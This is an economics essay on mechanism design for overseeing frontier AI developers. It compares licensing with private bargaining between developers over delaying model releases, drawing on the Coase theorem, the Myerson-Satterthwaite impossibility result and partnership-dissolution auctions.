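# Mechanism design for frontier AI oversight: centralised licensing versus private bargaining among developers

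## Licensing, private bargaining and the terms needed to compare them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. For each new model, they decide whether to train it, whether and when to release it, and which tests must come first. They have mostly set their own rules for these decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists the thresholds that several companies had adopted. Meta's policy was not to release a model in its "high" risk tier and to stop development at "critical". OpenAI's policy was to halt development at its own "critical" level until certain safeguards were in place.

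A developer that decides alone does not bear all the consequences. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients are harmed. Other developers may be harmed too, since a serious accident at one company can lead to suspicion of, and new restrictions on, all of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms have weak reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a firm that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival.

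A government can require AI developers to get a licence, or it can define who holds which rights and let developers bargain with each other. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules perform when people hold private information and use it to their advantage, offers a way to compare the two approaches.

### Permission from an authority, or a deal between developers

Licensing requires developers to get a public authority's permission before training or releasing a model, and the authority may attach conditions or payments. Medicines are a familiar example. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) note that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. The agency then decides whether the drug may go on sale. An AI licence would work similarly, with model tests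 in place of clinical trials. A bill in committee in the US Congress would require a licence for certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Some public checks on developers fall short of a licence. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register in which developers would disclose what they know about their frontier models without having to meet any standard. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) summarises a draft bill that would let developers release models unless a federal judge halted the release. Under a licence, by contrast, a developer cannot release a model until the authority agrees.

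Private bargaining means voluntary agreements among developers, with or without payments. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the example of two neighbours, Taney, who likes noise, and Marshall, who likes silence. If the law entitles Taney to make noise, Marshall can offer him money to stop, and if it entitles Marshall to silence, Taney can offer him money for permission. Similarly, one developer might pay another to hold a model back for two months of testing, or each might promise to wait if the other does.

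Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, describes the work involved in agreements to share computing power and data. Among other things, the parties must find terms that suit both sides, a legal form that reveals nothing sensitive before signing, and a way to check each other's compliance. A deal over delay would probably involve all of these difficulties.

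Private bargaining would also need a state to set and enforce the status quo, meaning what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Here, the state must decide whether Taney or Marshall gets his way, and enforce that decision, or the stronger neighbour wins.

The state must also choose how to protect the right it has granted. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone else may take the right without consent by paying a sum that a court or agency sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Calabresi and Melamed add inalienability, which forbids a sale even when both sides want it. A licence requirement partly resembles inalienability, because a developer without a licence cannot buy permission to release a model by compensating its rivals.

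A property rule also leaves valuation to the parties, who know their own stakes. Under a liability rule, an official sets the figure and may not know what either side has at stake.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, but outsiders see little of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. As Kwon and Casper observe, a model used only inside the company generates none of the user reports, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a released model does. Regulators therefore cannot reliably find out which systems exist or how the company uses them. At nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data.

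Frontier AI models are harder to examine from outside than other technologies. Hadfield notes that a researcher can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, and that a patent discloses how an invention works, whereas trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements cover the most advanced models. She writes that the only people who might know the answers to some of the largest questions about risk work inside the companies and owe them secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sets out what developers could reveal about such models, and its headings list information that outsiders lack: the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

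The developer also knows more than the authority about its test results, including which tests it ran, how hard it tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what it left out of the summary. An authority that ran its own tests would narrow this gap but not close it, because every test uses a finite sample. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that fails on one sample may well pass on another. The developer faces the same noise, but it can usually run more tests and look inside the model.

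Delaying a launch also has a cost for the developer, which includes lost sales, idle staff and computers, a weaker position against rivals, and perhaps a funding round that depended on the launch. The developer can estimate the total far better than outsiders can, but it has a reason to exaggerate if the estimate determines its compensation or its exemption from a rule.

Beliefs about risk also differ, even among people with similar training. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on machine learning. Hadfield describes Bengio and Hinton as very sure that AI poses existential risks to humanity, and LeCun as very sure that such concerns are ridiculous. Two developers could likewise read the same test results and disagree about how long to wait.

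Some of this information affects only what a decision is worth to the party that holds it. A rival that learned a developer's exact cost of delay would know how much to offer for a delay, but the delay would be worth the same to the rival as before. Information about danger also affects what the decision is worth to others. If the developer's tests show that its model can plan a cyberattack, that finding changes what a delay is worth to every company and household the attack might reach, whether or not they hear of it. Economists say that values are interdependent when one party's private information changes what the decision is worth to another.

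Beliefs don't fit neatly into either category. A belief based on unpublished evidence is informative to everyone, while one based on a different reading of shared evidence may tell others very little, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which is which. The distinction matters in bargaining because a developer that agrees to a delay for suspiciously little compensation may have found something wrong with its model.

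### Mechanisms and the conditions they must meet

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' actions or messages into a decision and payments. The idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, he defined a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. A licensing office fits this definition, with reports and test results as the messages. So does a negotiation, where the messages are offers and the outcome is a contract or no agreement.

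A party's type is what it privately knows that bears on the decision. In many models the type is a single number, such as a cost. Singh and colleagues treat AI regulation as a mechanism design problem. They define a provider's type as the whole probability distribution of the evidence its model would produce under test. The regulator sees only a sample from that distribution.

A direct mechanism asks each party to report its type, but the parties may not answer honestly. The mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is each party's best choice. The strict version requires this to hold whatever the others report. The weaker and more common version requires it to hold only on average, provided that the others are honest.

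Two further conditions often apply. The participation constraint requires that each party, knowing its type, does at least as well by joining as under the status quo. Budget balance requires that payments among the parties sum to zero, with no outside subsidy.

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses a simple sale to show how incentives and participation conflict. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each trader's two possible values are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. Trade benefits both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A mediator asks both traders for their values and, whenever trade is worthwhile, sets the price halfway between them.

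Suppose a seller's true value is $0 and he expects the buyer to be honest. If he tells the truth, he sells at $50 or $10 with equal chances, for an average profit of $30. If he claims $80, he sells only to the $100 buyer, but at $90, which raises his average profit to $45, so he lies. The $100 buyer similarly gains by understating his value, so the plan is not incentive compatible.

The first best is the outcome one would choose if all private information were known. Here, that means trade in three of the four possible cases. The second best is the best outcome attainable given private information and the other constraints. Myerson finds it for plans that treat the two sides alike. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are eager to trade, and the other two types are reluctant. When one trader is eager and the other reluctant, the mediator recommends trade only five times in six, at a price that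 gives the eager side the whole $20 gain. It cannot give more, because the reluctant side would then lose by taking part. Since a claim of reluctance carries a risk of no sale, the eager seller earns $33.33 on average whether he lies or not. Keeping traders honest in this way means that, one time in twelve overall, a sale that would have benefited both sides does not happen.

A private bargain has to satisfy both participation and budget balance, since nobody signs a deal that leaves them worse off than the status quo, and whatever one developer receives another must pay. A licensing authority can compel developers to comply, and it can collect fees or pay subsidies from public funds. Its power to compel is limited, however, because developers can stay out of the market. In the model of Singh and colleagues, a provider picks a licence from a menu and enters only if it expects to earn more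 than the entry fee. Terms that are too harsh drive away safe providers along with dangerous ones.

### The revelation principle

A negotiation or licensing process can take many forms, including sealed offers, rounds of haggling, hearings and appeals. Economists do not need to examine each one because of the revelation principle, which states that an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can replicate any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

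The proof starts from any equilibrium of any mechanism, in which a party of type t sends some message m(t), possibly a misleading one. The mechanism can be replaced with a direct one, in which each party reports a type to a mediator, who produces the outcome that the messages of the reported types would have produced in the original. A party of type t that reports honestly gets the outcome of m(t), and one that pretends to be another type s gets the outcome of m(s). But it could already have sent m(s) in the original mechanism, and because m(t) was its equilibrium message, it had nothing to gain from doing so. It therefore has nothing to gain from the false report either, so honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism and the outcome is the same as before.

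For example, suppose a developer would always claim twice its true cost of delay in a negotiation. In the equivalent direct mechanism, it reports the true cost and the mediator doubles it, so the developer has no reason to exaggerate further.

The revelation principle is mostly useful for proving impossibility results. If no incentive-compatible direct mechanism can reach a given outcome, then no contract, auction or licensing procedure can reach it either. This reasoning leads to the impossibility theorem for bargaining under private information, which limits the Coase theorem's conclusion that parties who can bargain without friction will reach efficient deals.

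The revelation principle needs more care when applied to actual institutions. Its proof relies on a mediator who is trustworthy and sticks to the announced rule. Confidentiality can matter too. In Myerson's second-best plan, a seller who valued the item at $0 and learned that the buyer had already admitted to a value of $100 would do better to claim a value of $80. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that a mechanism with one good equilibrium may also have bad ones, and the principle does not guarantee that the parties will reach the good one.

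Myerson extends the principle from hidden facts to hidden actions. The mediator then recommends what each party should do, and obeying the recommendation, like reporting honestly, must be in each party's interest. For AI developers, the hidden actions would include what a company does with a model internally after promising to wait.

### Two developers and one delay

A simple example illustrates these terms. Developer A has a model it can release now. Delaying the release for more testing costs A an amount c and spares another developer, B, a loss v. The loss might come from an attack on B's systems that uses A's model, or from an accident that turns customers and lawmakers against the whole industry. Only A knows c, and only B knows v. Both are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, say in billions of dollars, so every value in that range is equally likely and knowing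 one amount doesn't help predict the other. Both developers know this distribution.

The efficient outcome for the pair, or first best, is for A to delay when v exceeds c and to release otherwise. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.7, waiting costs A $300 million and saves B $700 million, so the pair gains $400 million. If the numbers are reversed, A should release at once. Applying this rule requires comparing c and v, but A and B may each gain by misstating their own number.

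The status quo depends on who holds the right. If A may release freely, A releases unless B pays for a delay. If B may block the release, it is delayed unless A pays for B's consent. Both arrangements are property rules. A liability rule might instead let A release without B's consent by paying a set sum, or let B force a delay in the same way.

In this basic form, c and v matter only to their owners. In practice, A's own tests may provide the best evidence about v, which would make the values interdependent. The example also leaves out everyone except the two developers. The outside harm, h, is the loss to the public that a delay prevents. When h is included, delay is efficient if v + h exceeds c, and A and B can both be content with a release that comes too early for everyone else.

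## What developers can agree with and without knowledge of each other's stakes

Bargaining between A and B could work well if each knew the other's number. The economist Ronald Coase made the classic argument for this view in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He objected to treating an externality as harm that one party does to another and asking only how to restrain the first. Restraining a party harms it too, he argued, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In the two-developer example, that means comparing v with c.

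### Bargaining when both sides know the stakes

Coase describes a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbour's farm. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to stop at two, so keeping the third steer means giving up $3. He makes the same choice under either rule because the third steer costs him the same amount.

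The same holds for A and B. Suppose again that c is $300 million and v is $700 million. If A may release freely, B can offer it, say, $500 million to wait. A accepts, and each gains $200 million, because A gives up a release worth $300 million to it and B avoids a $700 million loss. If B may block the release, A would have to pay at least $700 million for a release worth only $300 million to it, so it makes no offer and waits. A delays in both cases, but it is $500 million better off when it has the right to release.

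*Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) gives a short general proof in which one party makes a final offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose B makes the offer. If A holds the right, B offers A exactly its cost c and keeps v − c, so B wants a delay exactly when v exceeds c. If B holds the right, it can sell its permission for c, the most A will pay, and it sells only when c exceeds v. B collects the whole gain in both cases, so it wants the gain to be as large as possible.

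With both numbers uniform between 0 and 1, v exceeds c half the time, and by 1/3 on average when it does. The expected gain from these deals, compared with always releasing, is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, or about $167 million per release.

This result is now called the Coase theorem, which Medema (2020) states in two parts. Efficiency means that rational parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the right. Invariance means that they will reach the same outcome whoever starts with it. Invariance needs further assumptions, including that a shortage of money does not limit what the parties can offer. In the example above, if B had only $200 million to spend, it could not buy the delay when A held the right, yet it would refuse to sell A permission for $300 million when B held the right. The outcome would then depend on who started with the right.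 Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, credits Hurwicz with showing that invariance also depends on quasi-linear preferences, under which a payment adds to or subtracts from a party's welfare without changing how much the party values the thing at stake.

Coase called it very unrealistic to assume that bargaining costs nothing. The parties have to find each other, make their terms known, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If all this cost A and B $450 million, they would not arrange a delay worth $400 million to them. A would then release if it held the right and wait if B held it, and only the second outcome would be efficient. Coase concluded that when bargaining is expensive, it matters which party the law initially gives the right to. He also thought that doing nothing would sometimes be cheapest, because regulation has costs of its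 own and officials make mistakes under political pressure.

Rights also need to be clear before anyone can trade them. Deryugina and colleagues reviewed prominent environmental disputes and found that many went to court largely because the parties disagreed about whether the polluter had a right to pollute. A and B could fail to reach a deal for the same reason if no law settled whether B may object to A's release.

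Deryugina and colleagues list perfect information as a separate assumption of the Coase theorem. One could instead count private information as another transaction cost, which would keep the theorem true by definition. Treating it separately is more useful here because cheaper lawyers and faster meetings would reduce the costs on Coase's list but leave c and v private.

### Why private stakes prevent fully efficient deals

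If only A knows its cost c and only B knows its loss v, A has a reason to exaggerate c and B has a reason to play down v. They might still hope to get around this with a procedure such as neutral mediation or several rounds of offers.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no such procedure exists under fairly general conditions. They consider a seller and a buyer of a single object. In the two-developer example A is the seller, B is the buyer and the object is a delay. The theorem makes these assumptions:

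- The two values are independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain, and their preferences are quasi-linear.
- Either party can refuse to take part after learning its own value.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure leads to trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more.

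The overlap matters because a fixed price would work without it. If c never exceeded 0.4 and v never fell below 0.5, a delay would always be worthwhile and both sides would accept a price of 0.45. Gaps in the intervals can also make full efficiency possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces exactly that trade. But if every value in between has even a small probability, full efficiency is again impossible.

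The proof adds up what A and B must receive to report truthfully. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider mechanisms in which A and B report c and v truthfully. Suppose such a mechanism delays the release exactly when v exceeds c. If A's cost is c, the probability of a delay is 1 − c, the chance that v is higher.

A could claim a slightly higher cost, c + d. It would then get the same payments and the same chance of delay as a developer whose cost really was c + d, but each delay would cost it d less. To keep A honest, the mechanism must give it an expected gain that is larger than the other developer's by about d(1 − c). A developer with the highest possible cost, 1, must at least break even or it will not join. Adding up the small differences from a cost of 1 down to a cost of c shows that A's expected gain must be at least

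(1 − c)² / 2.

This averages 1/6 over all values of c. B is instead tempted to understate v, and the same reasoning gives it at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together, the two developers therefore need an expected gain of at least 1/3. Efficient delays produce only 1/6, which is too little to give both developers a reason to report honestly.

An outside mediator could cover the shortfall of 1/6 by collecting c from B and paying v to A whenever v exceeds c, and otherwise doing nothing. Each developer's report affects whether a delay happens but not the amount that developer pays or receives for it, so neither has a reason to lie. Each gains v − c from every delay, and the mediator loses the same amount. Its average loss is 1/6, which Myerson and Satterthwaite show is the smallest subsidy that can achieve efficiency. In this example the subsidy is as large as the entire gain from efficient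 delays.

A mediator that had to fund itself would make matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite derive the most profitable rule for a broker who controls all deals between the two sides. With uniform values, the broker arranges a deal only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2. The gain from delays, including the broker's profit, is then 1/12, or half the first best.

### The best deal that A and B can reach alone

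Without a subsidy, A and B must give up some worthwhile delays, and the calculation that proves the theorem also shows how many. For the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite find that honest reporting, voluntary participation and budget balance are compatible only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2 on average across the delays that happen. Under the efficient rule, the average difference is only 1/3.

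The developers can raise this average by dropping deals, and they lose least by dropping those where v is barely above c. If they delay only when v exceeds c by at least g, the average difference in the remaining cases is g + (1 − g)/3, because the excess over g is distributed like the original difference, scaled by 1 − g. Setting this average equal to 1/2 gives g = 1/4.

In the second best, A therefore delays only when v is at least c + 1/4. This happens with probability ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32, or about 28%, compared with 50% in the first best. When A delays, v exceeds c by 1/2 on average, so the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. That is about $141 million per release, or 84% of the first-best gain.

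This is a good result for the developers because, although 44% of the worthwhile delays don't happen, those delays would have been worth only about $119 million each on average. It may be worse for the public, which bears the outside harm h each time a worthwhile delay doesn't happen and has no say in which delays are lost.

### Reaching the second best with sealed offers

A simple negotiation can achieve this second best. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a rule, now called a double auction, in which both sides submit sealed offers. A names the price it wants for a delay, and B names the price it will pay. If B's offer is at least as high as A's, A delays and B pays A the average of the two. Otherwise A releases.

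Neither side will be honest under this rule, because each offer influences the price. Liang, in *Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, derives an equilibrium in which each offer rises in a straight line with the party's true value. If B offers a little more, a deal becomes more likely but the price also goes up. B balances these two effects by offering two thirds of v plus one third of the lowest price that A might ask. A's best response is to ask for two thirds of c plus one third of the highest price that B might offer. The two rules fit together when

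A asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and B offers 2v/3 + 1/12.

B's offer meets A's ask exactly when v is at least c + 1/4, which is the second-best rule. If a delay costs A $300 million and spares B $700 million, A asks for $450 million, B offers $550 million, and they settle on $500 million. If the delay spares B only $500 million, B offers about $417 million, which is below A's ask, and the deal falls through even though it would have been worth $200 million to the pair. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can produce a higher expected gain here, so a more elaborate negotiation would not help.

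The same rules have other equilibria, and most of them do worse. Liang describes one in which both sides settle on a single price x. A asks for x if its cost is at most x and otherwise asks for 1, while B offers x if its loss is at least x and otherwise offers nothing. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. If x is 1/2, the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the first best. If x is 0.1, the expected gain is only 27% of the first best, because A will rarely accept so little.

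Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1987), in *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found a very large set of equilibria, ranging from second best to worthless. They concluded that equilibrium theory gives no basis for recommending the procedure in practice. The abstract of *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), though, suggests that the procedure might be salvaged if bargainers turned out to use straight-line strategies. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* provides some evidence that they do. In the eight experiments it describes, subjects captured a large part of the available gains and behaved roughly as the straight-line equilibrium predicts.

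It's hard to know how far this carries over to two companies bargaining over hundreds of millions of dollars. The uniform distribution is also a favourable case. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, prove that for most beliefs the traders might hold about each other, the equilibria they study are inefficient. The 84% figure is therefore best read as a ceiling for this example, and real negotiations could easily fall short of it.

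### Why it now matters who holds the right

So far A has held the right to release, and B has had to pay for a delay. If B instead has the right to block the release, A must buy permission. Permission is worth c to A, and B loses v by granting it. The calculation is otherwise the same, so in the second best A buys permission only when c is at least v + 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and in the remaining 23/32 of cases the release is delayed.

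| Probability of delay | A may release freely | B may block |
|---|---|---|
| Both know c and v | 16/32 | 16/32 |
| c and v are private, best possible deal | 9/32 | 23/32 |
| No deals at all | 0 | 1 |

The invariance part of the Coase theorem therefore fails. When c and v are less than 1/4 apart, which happens 44% of the time, A and B don't trade, and whether A releases depends on who held the right originally. Private information has the same effect here as the transaction costs that worried Coase, even though A and B can talk and sign contracts for free.

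In this example, the two developers together lose about $26 million per release compared with the first best, whichever of them starts with the right. The loss comes from too many releases when A holds the right and too many delays when B holds it. Splitting the right between them can do better than giving all of it to either one. The choice between A and B still matters to anyone who cares about the outside harm, because there are more than twice as many delays when B holds the right.

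### Signing before anyone knows the stakes

Economists have tried relaxing most of the theorem's assumptions. One approach is to have the parties sign earlier. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that each party can walk away after learning its own value. They note that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found efficient mechanisms that needed no subsidy, but some parties would expect to lose by taking part once they knew their own values. If A and B sign before learning their values, they do not face that problem when they sign.

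In the two-developer example, they could agree that A will delay whenever v exceeds c, and that B will pay A

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not a delay happens, with A paying B if the figure is negative. Both would report honestly. If A exaggerated its cost, its payment would fall by more than it saved by avoiding delays, and understating the cost would also leave it worse off. The payments sum to zero and every worthwhile delay happens, so the pair gets the full gain of 1/6. Before they learn c and v, each developer expects to gain about $83 million.

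Some developers will regret signing once they learn their stakes. A would expect to lose if its cost turned out to be above about $590 million, and B would expect to lose if the delay turned out to be worth less than about $410 million to it. The contract therefore has to bind both, which raises the problem of enforcement.

This solution probably suits frontier developers better than the others discussed below. They know they will train more models, so they could agree on rules for delay before they know what those models can do or how urgently they will need the revenue. It would be imperfect because some private information lasts for years. A developer that is short of cash, or that thinks the risks are exaggerated, already knows that it will lose more from future delays than its rivals suppose.

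### Bets on what the other side reports

The theorem also assumes that c and v are independent, which is doubtful for AI. A very capable model is probably both expensive to hold back and more dangerous to other companies, so a high c would tend to go with a high v.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, show that correlation in private information can change the result completely. They identify the conditions under which a seller, facing bidders who know something about each other that the seller does not, can earn as much from an auction as if it knew exactly what each bidder would pay. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, extend this to a large class of problems. They argue that the gains people make from private information, which cause the problem in Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof,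 are an artefact of assuming that this information is independent.

The contract can make each party bet on what the other reports. Suppose c and v can each be only high or low. If c is high, v is high with probability 60%, and if c is low, v is high with probability 40%. The contract could attach a bet to any claim of high cost, so that A wins $200 million if B reports a high v and loses $300 million if B reports a low one. If A's cost is high, it breaks even on average, since 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 300 = 0. If its cost is low, falsely claiming a high one loses it $100 million on average, since 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 300 = −100. A large enough bet makes lying unprofitable without giving A any reward for honesty.

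The stakes become impractically large when the correlation is weak. If the two probabilities were 51% and 49%, the same average penalty of $100 million would require A to risk losing $2.55 billion for the chance to win $2.45 billion. Few boards would accept such a bet, and a company that lost might be unable to pay. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites earlier work by Robert showing that the result fails if the parties are risk averse or if there is a limit on what they can lose. It adds that the result also fails in auctions where payments depend only on the bids, including the most popular kinds.

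If only two developers are involved, B would be on the other side of A's bet and might misreport v to win it. McAfee and Reny show that a two-person bargain can still be efficient, but only under extra conditions on how the two values vary together.

The contract's designer also needs to know the probabilities accurately, and a developer's cost has to affect what it believes about its rival. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) shows that the result depends on which families of beliefs the model allows, and in particular on whether a party's beliefs about others reveal its own preferences. If a high-cost and a low-cost developer can hold the same beliefs about B, they will value every bet in the same way, so no bet can tell them apart. This seems quite likely for AI companies, whose opinions about rivals come from rumours,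 hiring and published results as much as from their own costs. Their stakes are probably correlated, but it's hard to see them using that correlation to make each other honest.

### Showing evidence

In all these models, A and B can only make claims. In practice, a developer could let an outside evaluator rerun its safety tests or show an auditor its sales contracts.

Even a rough certificate can help a lot. Suppose everyone knows that a delay by A would save B $1 billion, that A's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 billion, and that B makes one final offer. The delay never costs A more than it saves B, but B does best to offer $500 million, which A refuses half the time. Now suppose an auditor certifies whether A's cost is below $500 million, between $500 million and $750 million, or in one of a series of higher bands, each half as wide as the one before. B then does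 best to offer the top of the certified band, which A always accepts. A keeps part of the gain, and its exact cost stays secret.

A would find it hard to refuse the audit. Developers with high costs want a certificate because it gets them a better offer, so B will take a refusal as a sign that A's cost is low. This inference holds only if B knows that A could have produced the evidence. If A may simply not have run a particular test, B can infer much less from its silence, and a developer can choose not to run tests whose results it may not want.

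A has a reason to be selective in disclosing evidence about its model's danger, because B uses that evidence to judge how much it stands to lose. If A is free to release the model, B will pay more to delay one that looks dangerous, so A benefits from publicising alarming results and withholding reassuring ones. A might even put less effort into making the model safe. If B may block the release, A wants the model to look harmless. In both cases the developers would do better to agree in advance on a fixed set of tests and have a third party run them.

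Disclosure therefore suits AI developers' test results fairly well. An evaluator could limit its report to a broad level of danger, which would reveal little about how the model works. The cost of delay is harder to verify, because an auditor can check signed contracts and idle computers but not the value of launching before a rival. As long as much of c and v stays private, Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem remains, though over a narrower range of values.

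### Repeated dealing and larger markets

A and B might also learn about each other's stakes over several releases. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) models two firms over many rounds, where the upstream firm's actions affect the downstream firm's earnings. At the start, neither knows what the actions are worth. Without payments between them, their total loss compared with the best joint choices grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the downstream firm can pay for particular actions, it can learn which payments to offer, and the average loss per round falls towards zero.

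This is encouraging for cases where developers lack information about each other's stakes, but it doesn't cover a developer that hides its stakes. Scheid and colleagues assume that the upstream firm learns to do nearly as well over time as if it had always chosen its best action, given the payments offered. A more calculating developer could reject good offers in early rounds so that B learns to pay more later.

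Repetition could also restrain such behaviour. If A and B expected a hundred similar releases, they could agree that A may claim a cost above $900 million only about ten times, the number expected under the uniform distribution. A would then save these claims for the releases where delay really was expensive. But frontier developers make only a few major releases a year, and the stakes can vary greatly between them, so neither side would know how many claims to allow.

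Attitudes to risk could also help. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility result depends on quasi-linear preferences, and that two parties can trade efficiently if they are risk averse enough or if gaining or losing money changes their preferences enough. Either condition might hold for a small developer whose survival depends on its next launch, but a company that can easily absorb a $300 million loss is closer to the theorem's assumptions.

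An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several papers showing that, even when every value is private, trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows, because each trader then has less influence on the price. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and adding more would not create such a market, because only developer A can sell a delay of A's model.

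## How the starting allocation of rights changes the bargain

An undivided right costs A and B about $26 million per release, whichever of them holds it, because each knows in advance whether it will be buying or selling. If A may release freely, it can only sell a delay, so it gains by exaggerating what the delay would cost it. It gains by understating that cost if B may block the release, because A can then only buy permission. A developer that might end up as either buyer or seller can't tell whether exaggerating or understating its cost would help it.

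Suppose the law says that, unless A and B agree otherwise, a coin flip decides whether the release is delayed. Each developer then holds half of the right to decide. A can buy B's half and release, or sell its own half and wait. If A claims a delay would cost it $900 million, hoping to sell its half for a high price, B can tell A to buy B's half at the same valuation. Neither developer knows in advance whether it will buy or sell. Ayres and Talley, in *Solomonic Bargaining*, call this uncertainty an "identity crisis" and argue that it leads both sides to bargain more honestly.

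### Sharing a right between two owners

In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) study partners who jointly own an asset that only one of them will keep, such as a family house after a divorce. They assume that each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to them, that these values are independent draws from the same distribution, and that everyone has enough money to pay. They ask whether some voluntary procedure, with no outside subsidy, always gives the asset to the partner who values it most.

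Such a procedure always exists if the partners have equal shares. If one partner owns everything, none exists, which is the result of the impossibility theorem. Such a procedure exists for shares within a region around the equal split, and the size of that region depends on the distribution of values.

The paper grew out of a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to allocate licences for mobile phone networks by lottery. Before the draw, each of n applicants in effect owned 1/n of a licence, so they could have made an efficient deal. Once the draw gave one applicant the whole licence, the impossibility theorem would apply to any resale. Likewise, A and B can capture the whole expected gain of $167 million if they make a deal before the coin flip, but at most $141 million if they wait until afterwards.

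### How even the split must be

Let q be the probability of a delay if A and B reach no agreement, so that q is 0 if A has the right to release freely and 1 if B has the right to block. We can again compare the gain needed for the developers to be honest with the gain available, this time to find which values of q between 0 and 1 allow efficient bargaining. Segal and Whinston's *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* lists several papers that contain a version of this test, including Neeman (1999).

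An efficient deal delays the release whenever v exceeds c, so a developer A with cost c expects a delay with probability 1 − c. If c equals 1 − q, A expects a delay exactly as often with the deal as without it. On balance it neither buys nor sells, so it has no reason to shade its cost in either direction. If c is higher, A is mostly a buyer and wants to understate c. If c is lower, A is mostly a seller and wants to overstate it. To keep A honest, the deal must give it an expected gain that exceeds the gain of the balanced developer by

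(c − (1 − q))² / 2.

This averages (q³ + (1 − q)³)/6 over all values of c. For B the corresponding amount is (v − q)²/2, which has the same average. Even if the balanced developers gain nothing, A and B together need an expected gain of at least

(q³ + (1 − q)³) / 3 = 1/3 − q(1 − q).

With an undivided right, this is 1/3, as before. With a coin flip, it is only 1/12.

The available gain does not depend on q. Both c and v average 1/2, so the pair expects to lose 1/2 under any status quo. If it always chose the cheaper option it would lose 1/3, so efficient bargaining gains it 1/6. Efficient, voluntary and self-financing bargaining is therefore possible when q(1 − q) is at least 1/6, which means

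q between about 0.21 and 0.79.

The split can thus be quite uneven, and even more so with more partners. Cramton and colleagues find that when values are uniformly distributed, the largest share one partner can hold rises from 79% with two partners to 82% with 20 and 88% with 200.

That result would fit a case where developers compete for something only one of them can have, such as the next opening at a public testing centre, just as only one partner can keep the house. It would not cover several rivals who all want A to wait, because a delay protects all of them at once.

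### An auction for the right to decide

When the split is close to even, a simple auction is enough. A and B each submit a sealed bid for the right to decide, and the higher bidder wins and pays the loser half of its own bid. With uniformly distributed values, Cramton and colleagues show that each developer bids two thirds of its true stake in equilibrium, so the developer with more at stake always wins.

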